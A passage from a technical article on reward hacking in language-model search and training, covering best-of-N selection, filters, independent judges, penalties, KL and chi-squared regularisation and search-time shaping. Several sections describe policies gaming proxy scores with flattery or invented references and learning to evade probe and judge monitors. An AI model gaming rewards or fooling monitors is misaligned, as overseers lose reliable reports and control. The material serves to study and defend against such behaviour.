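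Real critics are never perfect, which may help, because an inaccurate critic may happen to slope in a useful direction where a perfect one would be flat. Markgraf and colleagues found no convergence problems on four control tasks when they treated the filter as part of the environment. They did find some when they built the filter into the policy and computed gradients through it, because those gradients vanish however good the critic is. When the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a correction penalty like the one in the drone study, which makes a proposal of 5 worse than one of 1.1.

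In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise filters that switch abruptly to a fallback controller for the same reason. Once the fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. They propose blending the policy's action with a safe one, giving the safe action more weight as the risk rises. The executed action then still depends partly on the policy, unless the safe action has all the weight.

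### How far does this carry over to text?

The basic argument for aliasing applies equally to drones and to a language model whose openers a filter deletes before scoring.

Removing a text filter that runs after the policy has finished should cause nothing like the fall from 212.6 to 11.2. The drone's filter intervenes during the flight and changes every position that follows, so the controller can come to depend on it. The text filter doesn't affect how the policy writes the answer, so removing it brings back the opener but leaves the content the same.

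Unlike the drone controllers, which learned to fly from scratch behind the filter, a language model has usually learned to write from a large body of text before anyone adds a filter. It can already write an answer without an opener, and may do so most of the time. With no pressure either way, the rate of openers may stay where it was, as in the calculation for A answers. The rate can also drift, for example if training on some other feature happens to favour a warm tone.

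The remedies from control are harder to apply to text. A correction penalty needs a measure of how far the proposed action was from the corrected one. This distance is easy to compute for thrusts, which are numbers. For text, one could count the deleted words, but that count is a poor guide to how much harm a passage does. Blending has no direct equivalent, because two sentences cannot be averaged.

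A filter that edits prefixes during a tree search is more like the drone's filter, because the policy continues from the edited text. A policy trained with such a filter may never learn to continue from its own unedited prefixes, so removing the filter could lower the quality of the content as well. None of the language-model experiments described here tested such a filter.

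## How can the damage be measured when the outputs look clean?

In the running example, a best-of-64 search returns a B answer 96% of the time, but its designers might well not notice, because they watch the winners' mean proxy score, which rises with N. That mean would rise with almost any score, even one unrelated to quality, because adding candidates can raise the maximum but never lower it.

Readers see only the winning answer, not the 58 or so A answers that the search discarded. If nearly every answer they saw began with flattery, somebody would probably ask why, but the filter removes the flattery before they see it.

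To find the damage, the designers need records of the raw winners, the raw candidates they beat, and the scores. A system that stores only cleaned winners loses most of this evidence.

### Grading the winners at several search budgets

The most direct test is to run the same questions at several budgets and have a judge that the search never used grade the winning answers. The judge can be a person, an answer key or another model, and should not know which budget produced which answer. In the running example, an accurate judge would give average scores of 6.75 at N = 1, 5.63 at N = 8 and 4.97 at N = 64. With 100 questions at each budget, the drop from N = 1 to N = 8 is 1.12 points with a standard error of about 0.15, so even a small test would show it.

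For best-of-N, one large pool of graded answers per question is enough to calculate the expected quality at every budget up to the pool's size, using the curve of quality by rank from *Whether or Where?*. A tree search needs a separate run for each budget, because the budget changes which prefixes the search extends.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reduce the comparison to one number, the capture index:

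1 − (gain in judged quality) / (gain in proxy score)

Both gains must be measured on the same scale. The index is 0 if the whole proxy gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if quality falls. Going from N = 1 to N = 8 in the running example gives 1 − (−1.12 / 0.38), or about 4. In the paper's own best-of-64 experiments, which used two larger reward models as the judge, the index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. Search still improved the answers, but the proxies trained on fewer comparisons overstated the improvement more.

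The judge also must not be used in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used its judge only for evaluation, and separately counted exploits among answers whose training reward had risen. Designers could make a similar count for a search by grading only the questions on which the winner outscored a single random answer. In the running example, all of those winners are B or C, compared with 57% of all winners at N = 8.

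### When the judge shares the scorer's errors

Suppose the search scores cleaned text, so that C answers take over, and the judge overrates unsupported claims as much as the scorer does. As N increases from 1 to 8 to 64, the judge's average rises from 6.93 to 7.17 to 7.48, while true quality falls from 6.75 to 5.99 to 4.11.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

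n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

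Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven families, whose votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy. Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions, since the answers were judged against the majority view of 100 people.

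Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

Neither study measured how much a judge's errors overlap with the search scorer's. Designers can check this on a small set of answers with trusted labels. If the judge and the scorer overrate the same answers, comparing the judge's grades at several search budgets will miss much of the damage.

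### Counting the opener and removing it

If the designers already suspect a feature, they can count how often it occurs in raw samples and in raw winners. The opener appears in 5% of samples but in 34% of winners at N = 8, so the search is selecting answers that have it. This alone doesn't show that the opener is an exploit, because a good score also makes sound reasoning more common among winners.

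A rare feature is hard to catch this way because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-N can return only what the policy produces. A feature's share among winners is at most N times its share among samples. If 0.01% of samples contained the opener, a best-of-8 search would return it, on average, at most once in 1,250 answers.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which exploits will spread during training from how often the policy shows a pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In one run without planted exploits, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 sampled answers showed any of the tracked patterns, and none of the patterns spread, even though the judge was vulnerable to them.

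The designers can measure how much a feature adds to the score by scoring each winner before and after stripping the feature. B answers drop from 8 to 5. If an independent judge gives both versions the same grade, those 3 points didn't reflect quality. The average drop across all winners at N = 8 is 1.0 point, but their scores overstate quality by an average of 1.8. The other 0.8 comes from C answers, whose scores don't change when the filter looks for an opener.

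If the search scores cleaned text, both tests miss the problem entirely:

| Reading at N = 64 | Search scores raw text | Search scores cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Winners with an opener (5% of samples) | 96% | 0% |
| Average score lost by stripping winners | 2.9 | 0 |
| True mean quality (6.75 without search) | 4.97 | 4.11 |

Even a detector for unsupported claims could give misleading results. When the search scores raw text at N = 64, only 3.6% of winners are C answers, a smaller share than in the raw samples, because B answers win instead. The claims therefore look harmless until the search scores answers without the opener.

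Wang, Du and colleagues ran the before-and-after test on real models. They wrote eight rules that each deleted one behaviour, such as formatting, disclaimers or concluding summaries, and rescored the remaining text. Together, the deleted behaviours accounted for only 6% to 30% of the growth in unearned reward after reinforcement learning, and little of it under best-of-N. Greater length was associated with 14% to 30% of the growth, which partly overlapped with the share from formatting.

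A separate probe, using questions about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist, found invented details that the rules could not detect. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against another did so less often, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. The ordinary test prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so they would hardly have revealed the inventions.

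### Looking for features that nobody has named

Wang, Du and colleagues also searched for exploits without a predefined list. They paired answers to the same prompt that had nearly equal judged quality but very different proxy scores, then had a language model describe how 228 such pairs differed. The descriptions fell into 25 categories, five of which appeared mainly in the answers the proxy overrated.

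*RewardExplainer* (2026) goes further by testing its explanations. It proposes reasons why a reward model preferred one answer, and keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the model's preference differed from people's and editing the feature named in the reason changed the model's scores as predicted. This could uncover the unsupported claims in C answers if the people comparing the answers notice the lack of support.

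Finding nothing in these searches also doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for measurable features that separate preferred from rejected texts. On a collection of human preferences, it rediscovered known biases such as length and formatting, but on one subset none of its 95 candidate features passed the statistical test. That subset may have had no such signal, or it may have had one that *UNMASK*'s feature types could not describe.

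### Running the trained policy by itself

Developers can measure the damage by sampling one answer per question from the policy, with no search and no filter, before training on search results and again at each checkpoint. In the running example, when the policy is trained on raw winners, the opener's share rises from 5% to 47% after three rounds as quality falls. As in the drone study, switching off the filter can reveal that the policy relies on it, which doesn't show up in filtered tests.

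Counting openers isn't enough here either. If the policy has learned from winning answers with their openers removed and has stopped writing openers, the count is zero, but quality still falls as C answers spread. A judge therefore has to grade the unfiltered answers too.

Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family to grade each answer against a list of criteria. One of the measurements is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. According to the paper, the stronger judge is not ground truth either.

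In one run by Wang, Du and colleagues, judged quality peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the proxy score kept rising until the end at step 600. The capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. A single test at the end would have shown an improvement over the original policy, but not that the last 230 steps added nothing to judged quality.

The training loss is a poor substitute for these tests. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping runs that had begun to exploit their reward. A rule that stopped a run once its loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of these runs and also stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both. A rule based on an outside evaluation stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs.

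### A second scorer and the score margins

Human grading is slow, so designers may want to rescore every raw winner with a second, independently trained reward model. Suppose the second scorer ignores openers but overrates unsupported claims, giving B answers 5 and C answers 7.5. Its average falls from 6.93 for random samples to 6.44 for best-of-8 winners, while the first scorer's average rises. The two scorers differ by 3 points on B answers and give C answers the same score. Disagreement also doesn't show which scorer is wrong.

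Neither reward model in the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues could verify facts. But on one policy's answers, one model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, while the other scored them about the same. Rescoring those answers with the second model would therefore have exposed the advantage the first gave to invented details.

Dalal and colleagues suggest measuring the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates, which requires no second scorer. If this margin is often tiny, small errors in the score may be deciding the outcome. In their high-school biology test with perplexity as the score, the margin was below 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections.

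The margin between the top two scores can reveal noise, but not a consistent bias. At N = 8 in the running example, the top two scores are equal in 53% of batches, and four fifths of these are harmless ties between A answers. The widest margin, a full point, would reassure the designers most, but it occurs only when a single B answer beats a batch of A answers because of its opener.

Other signals that need no quality labels have similar limits. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes several:

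- Evaluator Stress Tests change either the formatting or the content of an answer, and compare how strongly the score reacts to each.
- The Cluster Separation Index looks for answers whose internal representations are extreme outliers.
- Another method tracks a sharp drop in the size of the policy's final-layer activations compared with the original model.

The last of these can't detect over-optimisation in a search with a fixed policy, because the network hasn't changed, but it could help at the checkpoints of a trained policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also reports that a policy's internal activations differ between over-optimised and normal answers. These signals can flag suspicious answers, but a judge still has to determine whether the answers are worse. KL divergence is even less useful, because it measures how far the policy has moved regardless of whether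 the answers improved.

### Choosing a search budget

Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing a beam of two with a beam of one on a small validation set before widening a search. If the wider beam doesn't improve results, the score is too unreliable to support a wider search. The equivalent pilot in the running example compares N = 2 with N = 1, and quality falls only from 6.75 to 6.53. This drop would reach two standard errors only with about 130 graded questions per budget. Including N = 8 in the pilot would reveal the problem with far fewer questions.

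They also suggest estimating Δ/σ from labelled problems, by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers, and using it in their formula for the maximum useful pool. The designers must check the sign of Δ first, because the formula squares it. In the running example, A answers average 7 and the worse answers 7.75, so Δ is negative, but the formula would still give an enormous pool.

*Whether or Where?* proposes an audit of the highest-scoring answers. The designers draw a pool of answers for each question, grade them, and compare the mean quality of the top-scoring part with that of the whole pool. In the running example, the top eighth by score has a mean quality of 5.0, compared with 6.75 overall, which is evidence against using a large N.

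This was tested on 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question. A cap on N was chosen using half the data and tested on the other half. The top eighth was worse than average in only six combinations, all of them in programming. In those six, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, but the average gain across all 65 was only 0.85 points. The audit predicted almost perfectly where a cap would help, but so did a simpler measure of how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, predicted this no better than chance.

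Testing a pool of answers can't rule out damage in a search over more answers than the pool contains. If 0.01% of the policy's answers were C answers, only about one in 300 pools of 32 would contain one, but a search over 10,000 cleaned answers would probably return one.

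## What does a penalty change, and where does it fail?

A filter deletes an exploit from the text. A penalty leaves the text alone and lowers the score of every answer that contains the exploit, so a different answer can win. For each finished answer, the program computes

R − λc

where c measures the unwanted feature and λ sets how many points it costs. The program has to measure c on the raw answer. If it stripped the answer first, c would be 0 for every candidate and the penalty would do nothing.

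In the running example, let c be 1 for an answer with a flattering opener and 0 for any other answer. The penalty then subtracts λ points from every B answer.

| Penalty | Ranking by score | Mean q at N = 8 | Mean q at N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener, λ below 0.5 | B, C, A | 5.63 | 4.97 |
| Opener, λ between 0.5 and 1 | C, B, A | 5.52 | 4.04 |
| Opener, λ above 1 | C, A, B | 5.99 | 4.11 |
| 2 for the opener, 1 for unsupported claims | A, C, B | 7.00 | 7.00 |

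Any λ above 1 ranks A above B, but C answers then rank first, as they do when the program cleans the text before scoring it. A λ between 0.5 and 1 does worse than no penalty because it moves B below C but not below A.

With a second penalty of 1 on unsupported claims, A scores 7, C 6.5 and B 6, so the search returns an A answer from any batch that contains one. But this penalty requires detecting unsupported claims, which the designers' filters could not do. In a tree search, a penalty on finished answers also cannot recover a good prefix that the search has already dropped.

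### How large should λ be?

The simplest choice is a fixed weight λ, but the right value depends on how the scores are used. A λ of 2 is enough to rank plain A answers above B answers. But the opener adds 3 points to R, so an A answer with an opener would have a raw score of 10 and a penalised score of 8, while a plain A answer scores 7. A policy trained on these scores would learn to add openers to its good answers. Only a λ above 3 makes an opener lower an answer's score. If the program instead computed R from the cleaned text and c from the raw text, any positive λ would discourage openers, much as the correction penalty trained the drone controllers to propose safe actions.

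The designers can also set a limit d on how often the feature may appear, and let the program find the weight. A weight that enforces a limit in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch, the program updates it:

λ → max(0, λ + η(c̄ − d))

Here c̄ is the average of c over the returned answers, and η is the step size. The penalty grows while the feature is too common and shrinks once it is rare.

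Suppose the designers in the running example limit openers to 10% of best-of-8 winners and set η = 1. At first, 34% of winners have an opener, so λ initially rises by 0.24 per update. On the sixth update it passes 1 and openers almost disappear, after which λ moves back and forth across 1. No fixed λ would meet the limit exactly, because the share of openers drops from 23% to almost 0 at λ = 1. The changing λ meets the limit on average, but mean quality never rises above 5.99, because the limit applies only to openers and C answers have none.

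If the detector makes mistakes, λ has to be larger. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, calculated what a policy can expect to earn from programming problems that contain a loophole. Code that passes the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5, so a successful exploit earns 3.5. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, they put the expected reward at 0.8 for an exploit and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. These figures correspond to a penalty of 3:

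- Exploit: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- Honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the same penalty would leave an average of 1.4 points for an exploit and 0.65 for an honest attempt. An honest attempt scores higher on average only if the penalty exceeds 1.95 / (2a − 1), where a is the monitor's accuracy. That threshold is about 2.4 at 90% accuracy and 4.9 at 70%, and no penalty is large enough at 50%. These figures are rough, because the success rate changes during training and a real monitor may catch exploits more reliably than it clears honest answers.

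### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

Some features, such as length, are easy to measure. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded a model for any answer that contained a certain film quotation, and added a length penalty to discourage rambling. But penalising most exploits requires a detector, such as a second language model or a probe (a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activations).

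When a detector flags an answer, the program can penalise it or discard it. In a search with a fixed policy, discarding has the same effect as a very large λ, because the search won't select the flagged answer in either case. But in reinforcement learning, a discarded answer has no influence on the next update, whereas a penalised answer can make the policy less likely to produce similar ones.

*Steering RL Training* compared penalising flagged answers with discarding them on the same programming problems, using a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. The researchers tried five monitors: a perfect one, two versions of it with randomly flipped verdicts, a probe and a language-model judge. Exploits appeared in more than 20% of answers in four of the runs that discarded flagged answers, but in only one of the runs that penalised them. Despite its low accuracy, the judge gave some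 protection when used as a penalty, because it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits.

At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained by discarding flagged answers solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than policies trained with the penalty. The training method applies one reward to the whole answer, so penalising a wrongly flagged answer also discourages the sound code in it, whereas discarding the answer only loses a training example.

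A penalty can also be too small. In one run with a simulated 90% monitor, a few exploits escaped the penalty, and the average reward for exploits rose above the average for all answers. Training then reinforced exploits even though the monitor caught most of them. The researchers conclude that the expected reward of an exploit has to fall below the format reward that an ordinary wrong answer earns.

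Each of these comparisons had only three runs per condition, and the outcomes varied widely between runs. The most surprising result was that a probe with only 80% accuracy kept exploitation at 0% when used as a penalty, while exploitation with the 90%-accurate simulated monitor ended at 15% on average.

### When the policy learns to satisfy the detector

Wong and colleagues continued this work with ten runs per condition and up to 400 training steps, twice as many as before. They penalised answers flagged by a probe or a large language model judge, but most runs still ended with the policy exploiting the loophole. The final policies solved far fewer problems than one trained without the loophole.

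The monitors had looked accurate before training. To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared them with simulated monitors that made random mistakes in 10% or 30% of cases. The simulated monitors prevented exploitation as well or better, even when they started out less accurate. A policy can learn which kinds of answers a real monitor misjudges, which it can't do when the mistakes are random. With the judge, the policy added more text that made its exploits look legitimate. With the probe, the policy first relied on exploits that the probe already missed, and later the policy's internal activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

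The earlier probe may have done better because it was trained on exploits of the same loophole, while the later one was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three of their own runs, it prevented exploitation in repeats of those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, though, the activations shifted about as much as they had with the first probe, so the policy was still learning to lower the probe's score.

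A stronger penalty may make evasion more likely. Wong and colleagues found that interventions that give the policy more information about the monitor suppress exploits better but also lead to evasion more often. If penalties are frequent or large, they dominate the reward, and the policy can gain most by changing the monitor's output. Discarding presumably reveals less about the monitor, which would be an advantage, but it did worse in the earlier comparison.

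More generally, these failures occur because a detector is itself a proxy. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes every evaluator as a compression of what people want, which gives the same score to behaviours that differ in quality. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score. A detector that reports c has the same limitation.

In the running example, suppose the detector finds unsupported claims by looking for statements without a reference, and one C answer in five cites a source that doesn't exist. These answers make up 1% of the policy's output. The detector gives them c = 0, so they keep their score of 7.5 and beat every A answer. With both penalties, mean quality is 6.77 at N = 8 but falls to 5.58 at N = 64, where 47% of batches contain at least one such answer. If developers then train the policy on the winning answers, invented references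 become more common in each round.

A penalty on one feature also does not address exploits that nobody has identified. The third row of the first table shows this for C answers. A real example may be the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which accuracy on trivia questions fell after they penalised length.

### Penalties for distance from the original policy

Designers who can't list every exploit can penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual objective is

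E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[R] is the average proxy score, π is the new policy, π₀ is the original one, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers y. The weight β does the job of λ. The penalty is largest for answers that the new policy produces much more often than the original did. As Clay and colleagues explain, developers use it to prevent reward hacking and to keep the model's language fluent.

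The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

In the running example, mean quality is 6.72 for β = 5, 6.54 for β = 1 and 5.13 for β = 0.2. No value of β improves on the original 6.75, because the penalty limits only the distance the policy moves and not the direction.

The choice of π₀ also matters when training runs for several rounds. In the five-round loop described earlier, distance was measured from the previous round's policy, which let quality fall to 5.13. If developers always measured it from the original policy, with β = 1, further rounds would leave quality at 6.54.

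A search can apply nearly the same penalty without any training. In soft best-of-N, the program draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(R/β), so it often doesn't pick the top-scoring answer. With β = 1 and N = 64, mean quality in the running example is about 6.5, compared with 4.97 for ordinary best-of-64.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how strongly such a search should follow the score. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to look for the selection strength at which true quality stops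 changing.

This works when the turning point is a peak. In the running example it is the minimum, at N = 34, so a designer who applied the condition without checking whether the turning point was a peak or a minimum would choose the worst budget.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When only the top 5% were reversed, tuned soft best-of-N raised the expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around N = 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores served as the true reward. Where over-optimisation occurred, tuning recovered the peak true reward. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting ignored it and sampled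 from the original policy.

The method needs true scores for its calibration sample. If the judge that supplies them makes the same errors as the proxy, the calibration will contain those errors too. A single calibration from a good judge can be reused in many later searches, which makes it affordable to use people or an expensive model as the judge.

### KL penalties under heavy-tailed errors

Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty ineffective, just as they can make extreme selection useless. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, a policy can reach any average proxy score while staying as close as desired to the original policy. It does this by occasionally producing an answer whose proxy score is far too high.

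Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer per million. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 points of average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.00015. Average quality hardly changes because almost all of the answers are the same as before, and β would have to be enormous to prevent this change in policy.

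The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, and Kwa and colleagues think a policy trained this way would probably gain little or no quality if errors had heavy tails. Under the light-tailed conditions described earlier, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit, just as stricter selection does.

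Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that present reward models are not this easy to exploit. The highest-scoring text their optimiser found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A bounded score also rules out this failure, as in the running example, where R can't exceed 10. But bounds can remove useful information. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that capping a stock-trading program's reward would make it insensitive to huge gains and losses.

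### A stricter penalty on rare answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

½ · E[(π(y) / π₀(y) − 1)²]

where the average runs over the original policy's answers. Because of the square, it becomes very expensive to make a rare answer much more common. The best policy gives each answer the probability

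π₀(y) · max(0, (R(y) − t) / β)

with the threshold t chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now grows in proportion to the score above t, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the running example with β = 0.2, the share of B answers rises from 5% to 28%, compared with 83% under the KL penalty. The same β does not make the two penalties equally strict, however. At the same average proxy score, they give about the same quality here.

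To apply the penalty in a search, the program draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate t. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If scores range from 0 to 10 and β = 1, this takes on the order of 10 answers, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The same procedure with a KL penalty can need about e¹⁰, or 22,000.

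The main advantage is that N no longer controls how heavily the search relies on the score. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get steadily worse as N grows, while their method's performance never falls below a minimum set by β, however large N becomes. That minimum also depends on the reward model's average squared error and on how often the original policy produces good answers. In some cases, a KL penalty can't match the best possible guarantee at any weight.

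They compared the chi-squared penalty with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using four reward models and a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the policy without search, with the penalty's result first. MMLU here means the mathematics and chemistry questions from a large multiple-choice test.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +0.9% / −5.6% | −0.7% / −5.6% | +3.4% / +3.3% |
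| Gemma (2B) | +5.6% / +4.1% | +14.3% / +7.6% | +18.4% / +15.4% |
| Llama (3B) | +12.0% / +12.1% | +24.5% / +25.4% | +41.5% / +41.7% |
| Armo (7B) | +12.4% / +13.1% | +21.1% / +16.2% | +26.7% / +21.7% |

The penalty did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases, but the difference clearly exceeds the reported uncertainty only for the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made the policy worse. The comparison favours the penalty, since the researchers chose the best β for each case but not the best N. They expected small differences on these tasks because their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. They suggest testing the method on proofs, where the reasoning counts as well as the result.

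*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* uses a different KL penalty, which applies only to the prompt. A language model can predict the words of its prompt as well as its answer, and this method penalises changes in the prompt predictions during reinforcement learning. On three tasks, it kept exploits below 3% of answers, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was at least as good. The penalty constrains how training changes the policy, so it has no effect on a search with a fixed policy.

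### Penalties for uncertainty

A KL or chi-squared penalty treats rare answers as suspect. A program can also estimate directly how unsure the scorer is, by scoring each answer with several reward models. *Mitigations for Reward Hacking*, a blog post, gives the two usual ways to combine their scores:

- a lower bound, mean(R₁, …, Rₖ) − λ · SD(R₁, …, Rₖ), where SD is the standard deviation
- the minimum, min(R₁, …, Rₖ)

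Both lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree. The minimum needs no weight, but it lets one scorer veto an answer.

Suppose the designers of the running example add the second scorer from the previous section, which scores B answers 5 and C answers 7.5. The minimum for B is 5, and its lower bound with λ = 1 is 6.5 − 1.5 = 5, so B drops below A under either rule. C keeps its 7.5 under both rules and wins, because the scorers share the error. Their scores for C don't differ, so the penalty is zero for any λ. A third scorer that gave C answers a 4 would lower their minimum to 4, and A would win.

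Scorers trained on similar data are likely to share many of their errors, and Hossain and colleagues found shared errors even among judges from different companies. Shared errors limit ensembles of reward models, which "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023).

### Good answers lost to a large penalty

A penalty also lowers the score of any good answer that has the unwanted feature. Suppose that in the running example, excellent answers that begin with flattery replace some of the A answers and make up 1% of the policy's output. They have q = 9 and R = 10. With a penalty of 2 on openers and 1 on unsupported claims, an excellent answer scores 8 and wins whenever one appears. Mean quality at N = 64 is then 7.95. If the designers raise the opener penalty to 4, the excellent answers drop to 6, below A, and mean quality returns to 7.00. The larger penalty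 has no benefit, because B answers were already losing.

Uncertainty penalties have a similar drawback. Scorers may disagree about an unusual but excellent answer, giving it an average of 9 with a standard deviation of 2. At λ = 0.5, its lower bound is 8 and it beats an A answer on which all the scorers agree, but at λ = 1.5, its lower bound is 6 and it loses.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that an earlier cautious version of best-of-N is too conservative because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. The paper's own method, caution, also applies pessimism to uncertain scores. On GSM8K, caution's accuracy kept rising with N, while ordinary best-of-N improved at first and then declined. GSM8K answers are single numbers, so the result can't show how much the method would lose on open-ended questions, where a good answer may look unlike anything in the scorer's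 training data.

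## What can be changed in the search itself, and where does that fail?

A penalty on finished answers cannot recover a good prefix that the search has already dropped. Search-time shaping acts earlier, by changing which prefixes the search expands, keeps or prefers. Designers can change the guidance the search receives as it runs, the steps it can reach, its selection rule, or how much it searches.

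### Guidance that cancels out by the end

The simplest way to guide the search is to add or subtract points at each step, but a careless bonus can change which behaviour scores best. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. Similarly, if every step that looks sound in a text earns 0.1 points, twenty sound-looking steps of padding add 2 points to the score.

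Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they describe a form that avoids them, potential-based shaping. The designers choose a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each prefix. When the search extends a prefix s to s′, the program adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

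[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every finished answer has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for all answers to a question. Padding then adds nothing to the total, and the finished answer with the highest R still ranks first.

The theorem says that adding a potential-based term to the reward never changes which policies are optimal in any environment where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Any other added reward can change them in some such environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential-based terms remain the only safe additions even if the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves.

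In the running example, suppose a beam search samples N first steps, keeps two prefixes and finishes both. The designers set γ = 1 and assign a potential of −2 to prefixes with a flattering opener and 0 to all others. A B prefix then ranks at 8 − 2 = 6, below A at 7 and C at 7.5, so the search almost never keeps one. It still keeps C prefixes, and mean quality falls from 5.99 at N = 8 to 4.11 at N = 64, the same as when the program cleans all text before scoring.

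If the designers could also recognise unsupported claims and gave those prefixes a potential of −2, both survivors would nearly always be A prefixes, and mean quality would be 7.00. But a B answer gets its 2 points back when it is finished, so a beam wide enough to finish all eight answers returns the same winner as ordinary best-of-8, and quality falls back to 5.63. Potential-based shaping can steer a narrow search away from an exploit, but it leaves the errors in the ranking of finished answers, and a wider search finds them again. If the designers kept the −2 in place at the end, the shaping terms would no longer cancel and would become an ordinary penalty.

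### Priors and progressive bias

For some reinforcement-learning algorithms, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with different value estimates, which experience then overwrites. Similarly, designers can lower a suspicious step's prior P(s, a) in the PUCT rule so that the search tries it less often, but the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate.

In the earlier PUCT example, the next simulation after 100 visits would go to B. If the designers cut B's prior from 0.05 to 0.01 and give the difference to A, B's selection score drops from 0.842 to 0.808 and A's rises to 0.845, so the simulation goes to A instead. But this only delays B's lead. Assuming the program already has the right average for each answer type, B overtakes A in visits after about 600 simulations instead of about 500.

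A low prior can have a much larger effect on a step the search has never tried. If untried steps start with an average of 0, the search first tries B after about 160 simulations with the original prior and about 3,600 with the reduced one. This delay helps when the step is an exploit, but it hides an unusual good step just as effectively.

Progressive bias, a technique from computer Go, adds a separate term to the selection score:

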